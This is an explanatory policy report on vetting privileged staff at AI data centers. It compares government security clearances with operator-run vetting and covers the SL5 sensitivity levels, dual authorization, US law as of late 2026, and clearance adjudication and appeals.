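# Government clearances and operator-run vetting for privileged data-center staff

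## Privileged data-center jobs and the two ways of vetting the people in them

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips for training and running AI models. Its fences, firewalls and encryption mostly guard against outsiders, but many of the people who work there must be let past them to do their jobs. Privileged staff are those whose physical or system access would let them steal, alter or disable the facility's most sensitive assets. Vetting means deciding whom to trust with that access and later checking whether they should still be trusted.

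The United States has long used two ways of vetting people for sensitive jobs. In one, the government investigates a person and grants a security clearance, which makes the person eligible for access to classified information. In the other, the company that runs the facility (the operator) decides whom to trust, under a regulator's rules. Nuclear power plants use the second method, and airports use it in part. If lawmakers ever required a license to run a frontier AI data center (one that handles the most capable models), they could make either kind of vetting a condition of the license.

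Security specialists worry most about the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, called them an AI organization's "crown jewels". The files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A thief needs a disk, a cable or a network connection, and which of these a worker can reach depends on the job.

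### What each job makes possible

Hardware technicians replace failed chips, drives, cables and whole servers. They are in the machine halls constantly because hardware fails so often. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes failures that occur daily and sometimes hourly. A technician carrying a dead drive down a corridor therefore appears to be doing routine work. The drive may hold a checkpoint, a saved state that lets a long training run resume after a crash. A checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* tells operators to track and destroy retired hardware because someone could recover weights from it. Sabotage is even easier than theft, since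 a technician can disable a machine by pulling a cable, and one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks.

Specialists disagree about whether a technician could also read the weights out of a running server. Large cloud companies design servers to keep their own employees out of customers' memory, and defenders of those designs think that access to the machine hall would help a thief very little. Skeptics answer that a skilled team with unlimited time at a live rack would get in. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the skeptics some support in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a cross-industry task force. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host processor for part of their memory protection, and that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. It seems prudent to assume that a few technicians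 could extract the weights this way on their own, but that most would need help.

Network and firmware administrators can do more than people who handle the machines, even though they may never touch one themselves. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator monitor, restart and repair the server remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can change boot settings and install firmware, the low-level software inside hardware components. Guo and Tomlinson explain that malicious firmware can survive both a disk replacement and a clean reinstall. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management systems can spread across a whole cluster, so one administrator could alter many machines remotely. People who hold encryption keys belong in the same class because they can decrypt protected checkpoints.

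Network administrators also control outbound traffic. Some high-security sites cap the rate at which data can leave, but an administrator who can lift the cap, or route around it through the management network, can get data out much faster. A one-terabyte weight file takes a little over nine days to transfer at 10 megabits per second and about thirteen minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

Power and cooling engineers can shut down an entire data center, but they can steal almost nothing from it. Guo and Tomlinson list attacks on power and cooling among the ways to knock a data center out of service, though they leave the protection of those systems to separate work. The exception on theft is side-channel attacks, in which an attacker measures a machine's power draw or electromagnetic emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys. An engineer who works on the power feeds would be well placed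 to install a meter for such an attack. IAPS counts side-channel attacks among the neglected threats to AI hardware.

Guards rarely have a login worth stealing, but they control everyone else's physical access. A corrupt guard can admit a stranger or ignore an alarm. If the same guards run the cameras and door logs, they may also be able to erase the evidence.

Vendor engineers, who work for the companies that made the equipment, bring laptops, spare parts and firmware updates. They often know the machine better than the operator's own staff, so a single visit can combine a technician's access with an administrator's. Builders are easier to overlook because most of them finish before there is any model to steal. But IAPS describes attackers who tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and a backdoor built into the site remains after the builders leave. During a refit,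 builders also work close to live equipment.

The list also includes people who are not employees or do not work on site. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) counts supply-chain partners and customers as possible insiders. Researchers may also hold weights outside the data center. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data-center security, said that some weights are still on researchers' laptops, though probably fewer as time goes on. Guo and Tomlinson add AI agents, which act inside the system with some autonomy and for which background checks are useless.

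### The example site

The burden of a vetting rule depends on how many people it covers, so this section uses an example site, an invented data center with 400 regular staff. Twenty of them can reach weights, keys or firmware. Another 130 have unescorted access to the machine halls; most are hardware technicians, with some guards and facility engineers. The remaining 250 do other work. During a refit, the site also has 600 temporary workers.

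A rule for only the twenty would cover 5 percent of the regular staff, while a rule for everyone with unescorted access would cover 150 people, or 37.5 percent. During a refit, 600 of the thousand people on site are temporary workers. An operator that let them all in unescorted would have to vet four times as many newcomers as it had vetted regular staff. The grouping is also imperfect, because a cooling engineer among the 250 who works in a plant room and never enters a machine hall might still be able to shut the halls down.

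### The parts of vetting

A background check is one of five parts of vetting, though people use the term for the whole process. Suppose the example site wants to hire a firmware administrator. Somebody must first confirm that the applicant is the person named on the passport, because every later search relies on that identity, and a false one may have a clean record. Somebody then investigates by searching court records and debts, calling past employers and perhaps interviewing acquaintances. The investigation might turn up a nine-year-old drug conviction or a brother in a foreign ministry, but neither fact alone determines whether the applicant should get access. Adjudication is the step of weighing such facts and making that decision.

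The next part is continued monitoring, because a check at hiring cannot find an intention that does not exist yet. An insider may join an organization in order to harm it, but NPSA notes that something may also trigger the act during the job or even after it ends. The last part is appeal, because records contain errors, adjudicators make mistakes, and an applicant who loses a livelihood to one needs a way to contest it.

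The largest practical difference between the two systems is which records they can search. Federal investigators can search files that a private employer may not open, including earlier clearance investigations and intelligence holdings. The operator learns whether the person is eligible for a clearance, but little about why. It must still decide whether to let that person into a particular room, because a clearance alone does not entitle anyone to enter.

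An operator that vets on its own learns much less than the government does. Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Private SF-86", which is modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire but uses only sources a private company may lawfully consult. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough against a foreign intelligence service unless the government shares information or Congress grants new legal authority.

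A nuclear plant's own managers decide whom to admit, but federal law gives them access to FBI criminal records through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). AI companies lack this access. Lawmakers who wanted nuclear-style vetting at AI data centers would have to provide similar access, because the procedure would be worth little without those records.

| Part | Security clearance | Nuclear plant | Airport badge |
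|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Employer checks proof of citizenship; government runs fingerprints | Operator verifies identity and takes fingerprints | Airport operator checks documents and takes fingerprints |
| Investigation | Federal investigators search government and private records | Operator or its contractor investigates; FBI records come through the NRC | FBI supplies criminal records; the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) searches watchlists and immigration data |
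| Adjudication | Federal adjudicators | Operator | Airport operator applies a list of disqualifying crimes; TSA judges the security threat |
| Watching | Continuous vetting (automated record checks); holders must report certain events | Supervisors and coworkers report worrying conduct; drug and alcohol tests; periodic rechecks | Repeated TSA checks; Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new criminal-history events |
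| Appeal | Within the government | Independent review by the operator's management | TSA reviews its own assessment; the agency that holds a record corrects errors in it |
| Who answers for a mistake | Government for the decision; employer for what it failed to report | Operator, to the NRC | Airport operator and TSA, each for its own part |

If someone with a clearance turns out to be a spy, the operator can say that it relied on the government, provided it passed on what it knew. A nuclear operator has no such excuse, and the NRC can penalize it for a careless decision. The threat of a penalty encourages care, but it also encourages the operator to reject any doubtful applicant, since the NRC will notice if it lets in a saboteur but probably never hear if it refuses an honest technician. This makes the appeal route more important, and at a nuclear plant the appeal goes to the same company's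 management.

### What US law requires in December 2026

No US law now in force imposes a general duty to vet the staff of a private AI data center that does no government work.

State laws on frontier models come closest to requiring developers to vet staff. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report from the American Enterprise Institute, finds such laws in California, New York and Illinois, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, gives the text of California's law. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties", which would include a dishonest technician. A developer could comply by describing encryption and access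 logs without mentioning background checks, though it would have to carry out any checks it promised. The theft of weights counts in its own right as a "critical safety incident", which must be reported, only if it results in death or bodily injury.

These duties may also not apply to the company that runs the data center. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that the California and New York laws bind only model developers. A company that owns the data halls and rents out the machines has no duties under either law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered such companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

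Federal action has not directly addressed how to vet privileged staff at private data centers. CSIS reports that a June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement under which companies can give the government access to models before release. That same month, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A citizenship bar does not help an operator judge whether a given citizen is trustworthy. Udinmwen (2026), in *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires*, reported in June that the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act was about to expire with no replacement in sight, but that law concerned the federal government's own data centers. NIST's draft is guidance that private companies may ignore, and it leaves personnel to a separate effort.

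Some narrower rules apply to particular staff. Classified government work requires clearances. Many states license contract security guards and check their criminal records, so the gate guard at the example site may have passed a state check that nobody requires of the firmware administrator. An operator that also runs large grid-connected generators may fall under electric-reliability standards, which require criminal-history checks for staff who can reach grid control systems. Those checks are meant to protect the grid, and any benefit to the weights is incidental. Otherwise, operators vet staff as they see fit within employment law.

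Congress may still change this. In September, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, would place federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, modeled on bank and nuclear oversight. The examiners would have full access to facilities to test protections against theft, but the proposal contains no rule on vetting the companies' own staff.

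## Deciding which jobs need vetting and how deep it should go

If a license condition required the deepest available check for all 400 regular staff at the example site, most of the vetting effort would go to people who could do little harm. An operator can avoid this by grading the jobs before it looks at anyone's record.

Federal agencies already work this way. Under NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues adapt for AI, an organization gives every position a risk designation and sets screening criteria to match. For the government's own jobs, an assessor looks at the duties and estimates how much misconduct could damage the agency's work. The assessor then judges separately whether the jobholder could seriously harm national security. The two judgments together determine how deep the investigation goes. The assessor does not consider the person's character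 at this stage, so a firmware administrator with thirty years' service and a clean record gets the same grade as a new hire in the same job.

### Grading a job by the worst act it allows

A workable way to decide how deeply to vet a job is to consider the worst thing one person in it could do alone before anybody stopped them. Copying weights or keys should rank highest, because nobody can recall a copied file. Secret tampering comes close behind, since bad firmware may run for months before anyone notices. A shutdown ranks lower because, although expensive, it is obvious at once and the operator can usually recover. This ordering is a judgment, and an operator whose machines run a hospital network might reasonably put shutdown first.

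The grade depends on engineering as much as on duties. A technician who carries away dead drives belongs near the top if the drives hold readable checkpoints, but much lower if the drives are encrypted and someone else holds the keys. Job titles are therefore a poor guide, and the operator should work from the list of active credentials and door permissions, which often includes people who changed roles and kept their old access. Thiergart and colleagues want every grade reviewed once a year and whenever duties or access change significantly.

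Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, are also worth stealing, and RAND has extended its security levels to cover them. They are much harder to contain than a weight file because they sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Few data-center technicians know them, but visiting researchers do, and grading jobs only by access to weights would miss those researchers.

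### Shrinking the group before vetting it

Vetting is slow and uncertain, so it makes sense to reduce how many people need the deepest kind. The cheapest way is to limit what each login can do. Someone who restarts servers does not need permission to install firmware, and a guard who watches the cameras does not need permission to delete the footage.

Thiergart and colleagues take this much further for the weights, which they would keep in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Nobody could open an interactive coding session inside one. Researchers would submit code and get results back without ever holding a copy of the weights. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national AI security program, likewise calls for hardening every interface to the weights, including those insiders use, against copying or unilateral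 changes.

For the powers that remain, dual authorization makes the system refuse a sensitive command until two authorized people approve it. An operator can enforce this with an approval workflow, or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds enough of it to act alone. For firmware and configuration changes, *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, myctrl.tools' copy of the NIST control, requires two people with the skill to judge whether the change is correct. Approval from a manager who cannot read the firmware adds very little protection.

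A hypothetical example shows how much it can help to require a second person. Suppose each privileged person has a 1 percent chance of being willing to steal the weights, independently of everyone else. If 150 people could do it alone, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 78 percent. With 20 people it is 18 percent. If the theft needs two of those 20, the chance that at least two are willing drops to 1.7 percent. That last figure is optimistic because it assumes independence, and a foreign service that has recruited one administrator will ask which colleagues are in debt. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous in an emergency. Operators tend to deal with this by keeping emergency accounts that bypass the rule, and the people who hold those accounts belong in the top grade.

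An escort provides a second person to check physical work, as dual authorization does for commands. An escorted worker needs less vetting because someone trusted is watching, but this fails if the escort is distracted or cannot tell a repair from a theft. Vetting people does not cover AI agents that hold privileged credentials, so only permissions and approvals can restrain them.

### The five sensitivity levels

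RAND's 2024 report on model weights listed insiders among the threats. Its catalogue of attacks, which Nevo reprints, has a human intelligence category that includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which an adversary gets its own person hired. One of RAND's priorities was to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field by contributors from RAND, the security company Irregular and elsewhere. The 2024 report also defined five security levels for AI organizations. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

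The SL5 Task Force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, is now turning that level into a standard. It aims to let US labs put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to, according to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. One of its working groups handles personnel. The standard is voluntary and still a preliminary draft, but it contains the most developed scheme so far for grading AI jobs.

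Thiergart and colleagues give every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the protected models and to security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 is custody of the weights. They leave the exact boundaries, the adjudication criteria and the hard cases to a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, dated November 2025. The main requirements are these:

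| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations the person accepts | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | "Private SF-86" disclosure packet | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Same packet | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1 | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-3 | Same packet | More than SenL-2 | Adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | Between 18 and 13 months |
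| SenL-4 | Packet plus verified interviews with the person and with references | More than SenL-3 | Adds acknowledgment of dual authorization and notice of travel | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-5 | As SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of how the person uses the most restricted systems | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

Staff are also rescreened when they move to a job that requires a higher level of vetting, or when monitoring produces a worrying result. People who start work before their vetting is finished may have only provisional access, with extra controls to compensate for the unfinished vetting.

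Over ten years, a SenL-1 employee would go through six rescreenings and a SenL-5 employee nine, a smaller difference than one might expect. Most of the extra scrutiny at the top comes from interviews and monitoring. The bottom level is surprisingly demanding. Even a receptionist would complete the Private SF-86, while ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, as Gekker and colleagues point out. A lab that volunteers for SL5 may accept that, but a regulator writing a license condition should probably start with something lighter for people who never go near a machine hall.

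The physical rules are stricter. Any system with a network path to protected information must be inside a "Red Zone", a hardened area built to an adapted version of the government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendor engineers, must be continuously escorted by a SenL-5 holder and have all their activities logged. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, part of the web edition updated in June 2026, keeps both the entry rule and the two-person rule.

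For commands that touch the weights, only one of the two approvers has to be a SenL-5 custodian. The other can hold a lower level, which lets an operator take administrators out of the top group without taking away their work.

### Government partnership or private vetting

The March draft described the five levels as the best approximation of government clearances that private companies could manage. The web edition offers two routes. In the first, set out in the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, a lab enters a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates under its existing powers. The task force expects this to give the strongest assurance, but the government must agree to it and may need new legal authority. Government rules on reinvestigation would then replace the 18-to-13-month schedule. The second route is the SenL system, which a lab can start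 without anyone's permission, though it would work much better if the government shared information.

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still puts the adequacy of private vetting first among the problems on which the task force wants outside advice. The task force also has no agreed way to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and it is unsure how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow.

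Thiergart and colleagues assume an adversary that can devote the equivalent of a thousand experts, years of work and up to a billion dollars to a single operation. An intelligence service with those resources can give its candidates real degrees, real employers and references who will vouch for them. Private interviewers might catch a careless liar, but they cannot search intelligence files for a known contact of that service. This gap matters much less for SenL-2 employees, who could not access the weights even if they were dishonest. Private vetting therefore seems reasonable for the lower levels but incomplete for the highest, where dual authorization has to cover part of what the check may miss.

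Gekker and colleagues more firmly favor government involvement. They drew their priorities from more than 20 experts, 14 of whom scored the options at a workshop. Adapting government background checks for sensitive AI staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness, which weighs importance against effort and how much others are already doing. It did not make the top ten for importance, so this is a fairly modest endorsement. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both this agenda and RAND's 2024 report, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it might appear.

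The agenda's most useful suggestion falls between the two routes. The government could run selected parts of a clearance investigation on AI researchers in sensitive roles, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. That would give private employers information they cannot get themselves. Gekker and colleagues also want companies to consider finances, foreign contacts, drug use and online behavior together, to repeat the checks, and to let even vetted staff see only what their work requires. They warn that overly strict rules can slow research, put off talented applicants and leave a company dependent on a few approved people.

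Nevo proposes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the screening with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most clearance investigations. Nevo accepts that this may require exceptions to employment law and cites the nuclear regulator as a precedent. The proposal also includes a clear procedure for staff to contact the government if they receive threats or notice something suspicious. Vetting schemes usually leave this out, but an employee who honestly passed every check can still face extortion.

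### What the defense authorization act asks for

Congress has taken one step toward such rules for AI that the military buys. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for these systems. (Gekker and colleagues cite the provision as Section 1627, its number in a proposal.) The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers source code, training data and model weights. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the systems under an agreement with the department, so it would cover a commercial data center holding a military model.

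The act contains little about personnel. According to the text in AGORA, the framework must address risks to and from the department's workforce, including insider threats, and must include security training. Those requirements cover the department's own staff. Contractors' staff are covered only indirectly, through the security requirements that the department must add to its contracting rules. The section does not mention background checks, clearances or job grades.

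Its general principles would still fit a graded scheme. Protection has to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do, and the strictest tier must resemble the protection of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. The framework should also build on NIST's catalogue, which already contains the controls on position risk and screening. The department could therefore require graded vetting without inventing new controls, but it must weigh any such requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

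The standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a national-security law publication. The neighboring Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. That policy must address unauthorized access, among other risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Secretary had to update Congress on the progress of Section 1513 within 180 days, by mid-June 2026.

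The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act may add to this. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had a separate version. LawAI, which researches AI law, lists AI procurement among the drafts' subjects. An operator that hosts military models should check the final text for personnel terms before it settles its own grades.

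### Grading the example site

Most of the 250 staff who have no unescorted access to the machine halls would fall into SenL-1 or SenL-2. A cooling engineer who could shut the halls down from a plant room might need SenL-3. The twenty people who can reach weights, keys or firmware start at SenL-5.

Most of the expense comes from the 130 others who walk the halls alone. If the machines there hold protected models, the halls are Red Zones, and the SL5 rules leave the operator two choices. It can put all 130 at SenL-5, which makes a top group of 150, or it can have most of them escorted. If one escort can properly watch three people, the operator could make 33 of the 130 full-time escorts at SenL-5 for the remaining 97, and the top group would be 53. But a quarter of the hall workforce would then be watching repairs instead of making them.

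The next step is to remove the administrators' standing access, meaning credentials that work at any hour without anyone's approval. In this example, twelve of the original twenty staff are network and firmware administrators, and the other eight hold keys or handle weights. An administrator now requests access to a particular machine for a particular hour, a custodian approves both the access and the change, and the permission then expires. Three of the twelve have to run the approval system, and they stay at the top level because they could grant themselves any access. The other nine move down to SenL-4, where they still go through interviews.

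| Arrangement | Reach weights, keys or firmware | Hall staff at SenL-5 | Top group | Top-level rescreenings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall staff enter alone; administrators keep standing access | 20 | 130 | 150 | 138 |
| Most hall staff escorted; administrators keep standing access | 20 | 33 | 53 | 49 |
| Most hall staff escorted; nine administrators lose standing access | 11 | 33 | 44 | 41 |

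Ending standing access removes only nine people from the top group, while requiring escorts removes 97. But each of those nine administrators could have altered machines across the whole cluster from a desk, whereas a technician in the hall can reach only one rack at a time. An operator that can make only one change should probably end the administrators' standing access, which requires new software and some patience but no extra staff.

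The top group cannot shrink much further while the two-person rule applies. Keeping two people in one hall around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for vacation. The eleven people in the last row could barely cover one hall and would have no time for other work.

The top level can easily grow again. If the operator gives the nine administrators permanent emergency accounts, they return to it. If it gives escorted technicians firmware logins to speed up repairs, they belong there too, because an escort in the hall cannot see what they do with those logins at home.

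Escorting temporary workers is impractical during a refit. At one escort for every three workers, 600 workers would need 200 escorts, which is more people than the top group has in any row of the table. The operator would do better to remove the drives and cut every network path to protected information before the work starts. Under the SL5 definitions, the hall is then no longer a Red Zone, and the builders can work there without SenL-5 escorts, provided that the operator searches the hall for implanted devices before reconnecting it.

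## Getting government clearances for data-center staff

Under US rules, an agency can clear only someone who needs access to classified information for government work, so an operator that has graded its jobs cannot simply request clearances for everyone in the top group. Commercial model weights are normally unclassified, however much damage their theft would do, because the government can classify only information that it owns or controls or that someone produces for it. An agency therefore cannot clear a firmware administrator who protects only commercial weights.

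An agency also cannot clear people just because they work in a sensitive building. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), in the Federal Register, forbids agencies to grant eligibility "solely to permit entry to, or ease of movement within, controlled areas" if they can reasonably keep the person away from classified information.

Suppose the Defense Department wants to run a classified model in one hall at the example site. Eight of the twenty people who have access to weights, keys or firmware would work on it, so they would need clearances.

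### The company's own clearance

Before any of the eight can see classified information, the operator needs a facility clearance, a government decision that the company is eligible for access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* bars a company from applying for itself. A government contracting office or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and can do so as early as the bidding stage. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then checks whether the company has a "bona fide need" for access under a classified contract, according to DCSA's *Facility Clearance Roadmap*.

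The company must be organized and located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the head of its insider-threat program all need clearances. One employee may hold both security posts, so the operator in this example would need at least ten clearances: eight for the technical staff, one for the senior manager and one for the employee in both security posts. The other twelve people in the group of twenty and the 130 others who enter the halls unescorted would remain uncleared.

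The government also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. It wants to know whether a foreign investor, lender or customer could use its power over the company to obtain classified information or disrupt classified work. AI data centers cost so much that their builders often look abroad for money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture. Foreign money does not rule out a facility clearance, but the company may have to change how it is run. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations match the remedy to the foreign owner's power:

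| Foreign owner's position | Possible remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the owner has no access to classified information |
| A board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to the most sensitive categories may need a separate government finding |
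| Effective control, with stricter separation | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens exercise the owner's votes |

If the foreign interest holds debt instead of shares, the company may have to repay or renegotiate it.

A company can also put its classified work in a separate legal entity. *How to become a cleared facility* (Fields, 2022) lists this as an option for universities that do not want to clear the whole institution. Under the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, when a subsidiary does all the classified work, the government may exclude the parent from classified information instead of clearing it. An AI developer could use this structure for the one classified hall, but the parent's staff would still hold the commercial weights and would get no clearances from it.

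### From the questionnaire to the decision

The operator must next determine that each of the eight employees needs access for the contract. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors must keep requests to a minimum and not build up "a cache of cleared employees". The operator cannot request clearances for its other twelve top-level staff just to learn more about them. It also cannot request them for a vendor's engineers or a security company's guards, whose own employers must do that. It can start the process for a new hire who has accepted a written job offer if the job begins within 45 days of the clearance.

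Each employee then completes the SF-86, the government questionnaire on which the SL5 draft models its private version. It covers topics including relatives, foreign contacts, past jobs, debts, drug use and arrests. The operator's security officer may check the answers for completeness but may not share them within the company or use them for any other purpose. If an administrator lists a large gambling debt, the operator cannot revoke the administrator's keys to the commercial weights because of that answer.

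The operator submits fingerprints, and the government investigates at one of two tiers. The lower tier covers Confidential and Secret information and the Energy Department's L access. The higher tier covers Top Secret information, the Energy Department's Q access, and sensitive compartmented information, which comes from protected intelligence sources. Investigators begin with automated record searches. Where the tier requires interviews, they use them to explore possible problems. Some agencies add a polygraph. The government usually accepts a recent investigation of the same depth, so a technician who comes from a cleared job may not need a new one.

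The investigation tier depends on how secret the information is, which makes it poorly suited to data centers. An administrator who could install malicious firmware on every machine in a classified hall may get the lower-tier investigation if the model there is only Secret, while an analyst who reads one Top Secret report a year would get the higher-tier one.

A government adjudicator then weighs the findings under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes as the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The directive has 13 guidelines:

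- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behavior
- personal conduct
- finances
- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

The adjudicator has to consider the whole person, including favorable information. If an applicant has a nine-year-old drug conviction and a brother in a foreign ministry, the adjudicator would consider how serious the offense was, how old the applicant was at the time and whether it is likely to happen again. Nine years without another incident would help a great deal. The brother is harder to assess. The adjudicator would ask which country employs him, whether that country is known to target Americans for secrets, how close the two are and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. Leaving either fact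 off the form could do more harm than the fact itself, because SEAD 4 treats deliberate falsification as a sign that a person may not protect secrets.

Access must be "clearly consistent" with the national interest, and any doubt counts against the applicant, so the adjudicator does not need to show that the applicant is dangerous. Besides simply approving or denying access, the adjudicator may approve someone with a warning or recommend an exception with measures to manage a particular risk. AI companies probably lose some good people because of this standard. In a report on bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis, LawAI warns that the drug rules could disqualify or discourage applicants from places like Silicon Valley. It suggests looking back over fewer years or granting more waivers.

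The eight employees may be able to start before all this is finished. The government can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if it has found nothing adverse. It can withdraw that eligibility, and the employee cannot appeal. Only US citizens can receive temporary eligibility or a full clearance, though non-citizens may receive a narrow form of limited access. After approval, the employee signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the operator may then give them access to the classified information their job requires.

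### What investigators can search and what they do not assess

In any clearance investigation, government investigators can ask the Treasury to search records of foreign travel and reports of large cash transactions, money moved across borders, foreign bank accounts and suspected money laundering. Employees with access must also consent to searches of their bank records, credit reports and commercial travel records until three years after their access ends. Under the order in the Federal Register, investigators may use this consent only for specific reasons, such as heavy debt, unexplained wealth or credible grounds to suspect a leak to a foreign power.

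SEAD 4 also lets adjudicators count classified counterintelligence information against an applicant. A private employer might confirm that an applicant worked for a trading company in Vienna, but only the government is likely to know that the company is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Access to this information is the best reason to want government vetting for the few people who can copy weights.

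Investigators do not assess whether a person is fit for a particular job in a data center. The executive order keeps eligibility for classified information separate from hiring decisions. Nobody in the process tests whether an administrator would recognize a malicious firmware update, or whether a guard would stop a senior manager who had forgotten a badge. Adjudicators consider a history of heavy drinking, but they do not check whether a technician is sober and awake during a night shift. The operator has to make those judgments itself, without the questionnaire.

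### Appeals and the courts

If the government intends to deny one of the eight a clearance, the employee can contest the decision. The Department of Defense directive *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets out the process for contractors' staff. The employee receives a written statement of reasons and has 20 days to answer it. The employee may then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and may bring a lawyer and question witnesses there. The losing side can appeal to a board, which reviews the judge's decision for errors but accepts no new evidence. An employee who loses generally has to wait a year before applying again.

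People who believe an agency took away their clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing can file a separate appeal. In January 2024, the Department of Energy proposed adding that appeal to its own clearance rules for both federal and contractor employees. AI companies' staff might well need it, since some of the people with the deepest access are also the most likely to notice a safety problem.

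The courts offer much less. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a submarine refit base in Washington State, in a job that required a clearance. The Navy denied him the clearance because he had been convicted of assault and illegal gun possession and had left two other gun convictions off a job application, and then dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissals.

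The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could not decide whether the Navy had been right to deny the clearance. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, whether it had followed the required procedures and whether it could have moved Egan to a less sensitive job. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting how a person will behave, which outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess. It held that the power to make that prediction comes from the president's constitutional authority over national security information, but it left Congress room to provide otherwise.

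Lower courts have applied *Egan* broadly and usually refuse to reconsider a denial, even when the applicant alleges discrimination. They are more willing to review whether the agency followed its own rules. In *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out, but judges disagree about how far that reasoning extends to clearances.

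*Egan* does not protect every decision an employer makes after a denial. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), an engineer of Iranian descent lost his job after the government refused him a clearance, and alleged that the company had kept other engineers who had no clearance. A federal appeals court agreed to hear the claim because it concerned Raytheon's conduct and not the government's decision, though Raytheon won on the evidence. A data-center operator that dismisses a technician in the same position should be able to show that the job required a clearance and that it applies this requirement equally to everyone in that job.

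### Ways around the need for classified work

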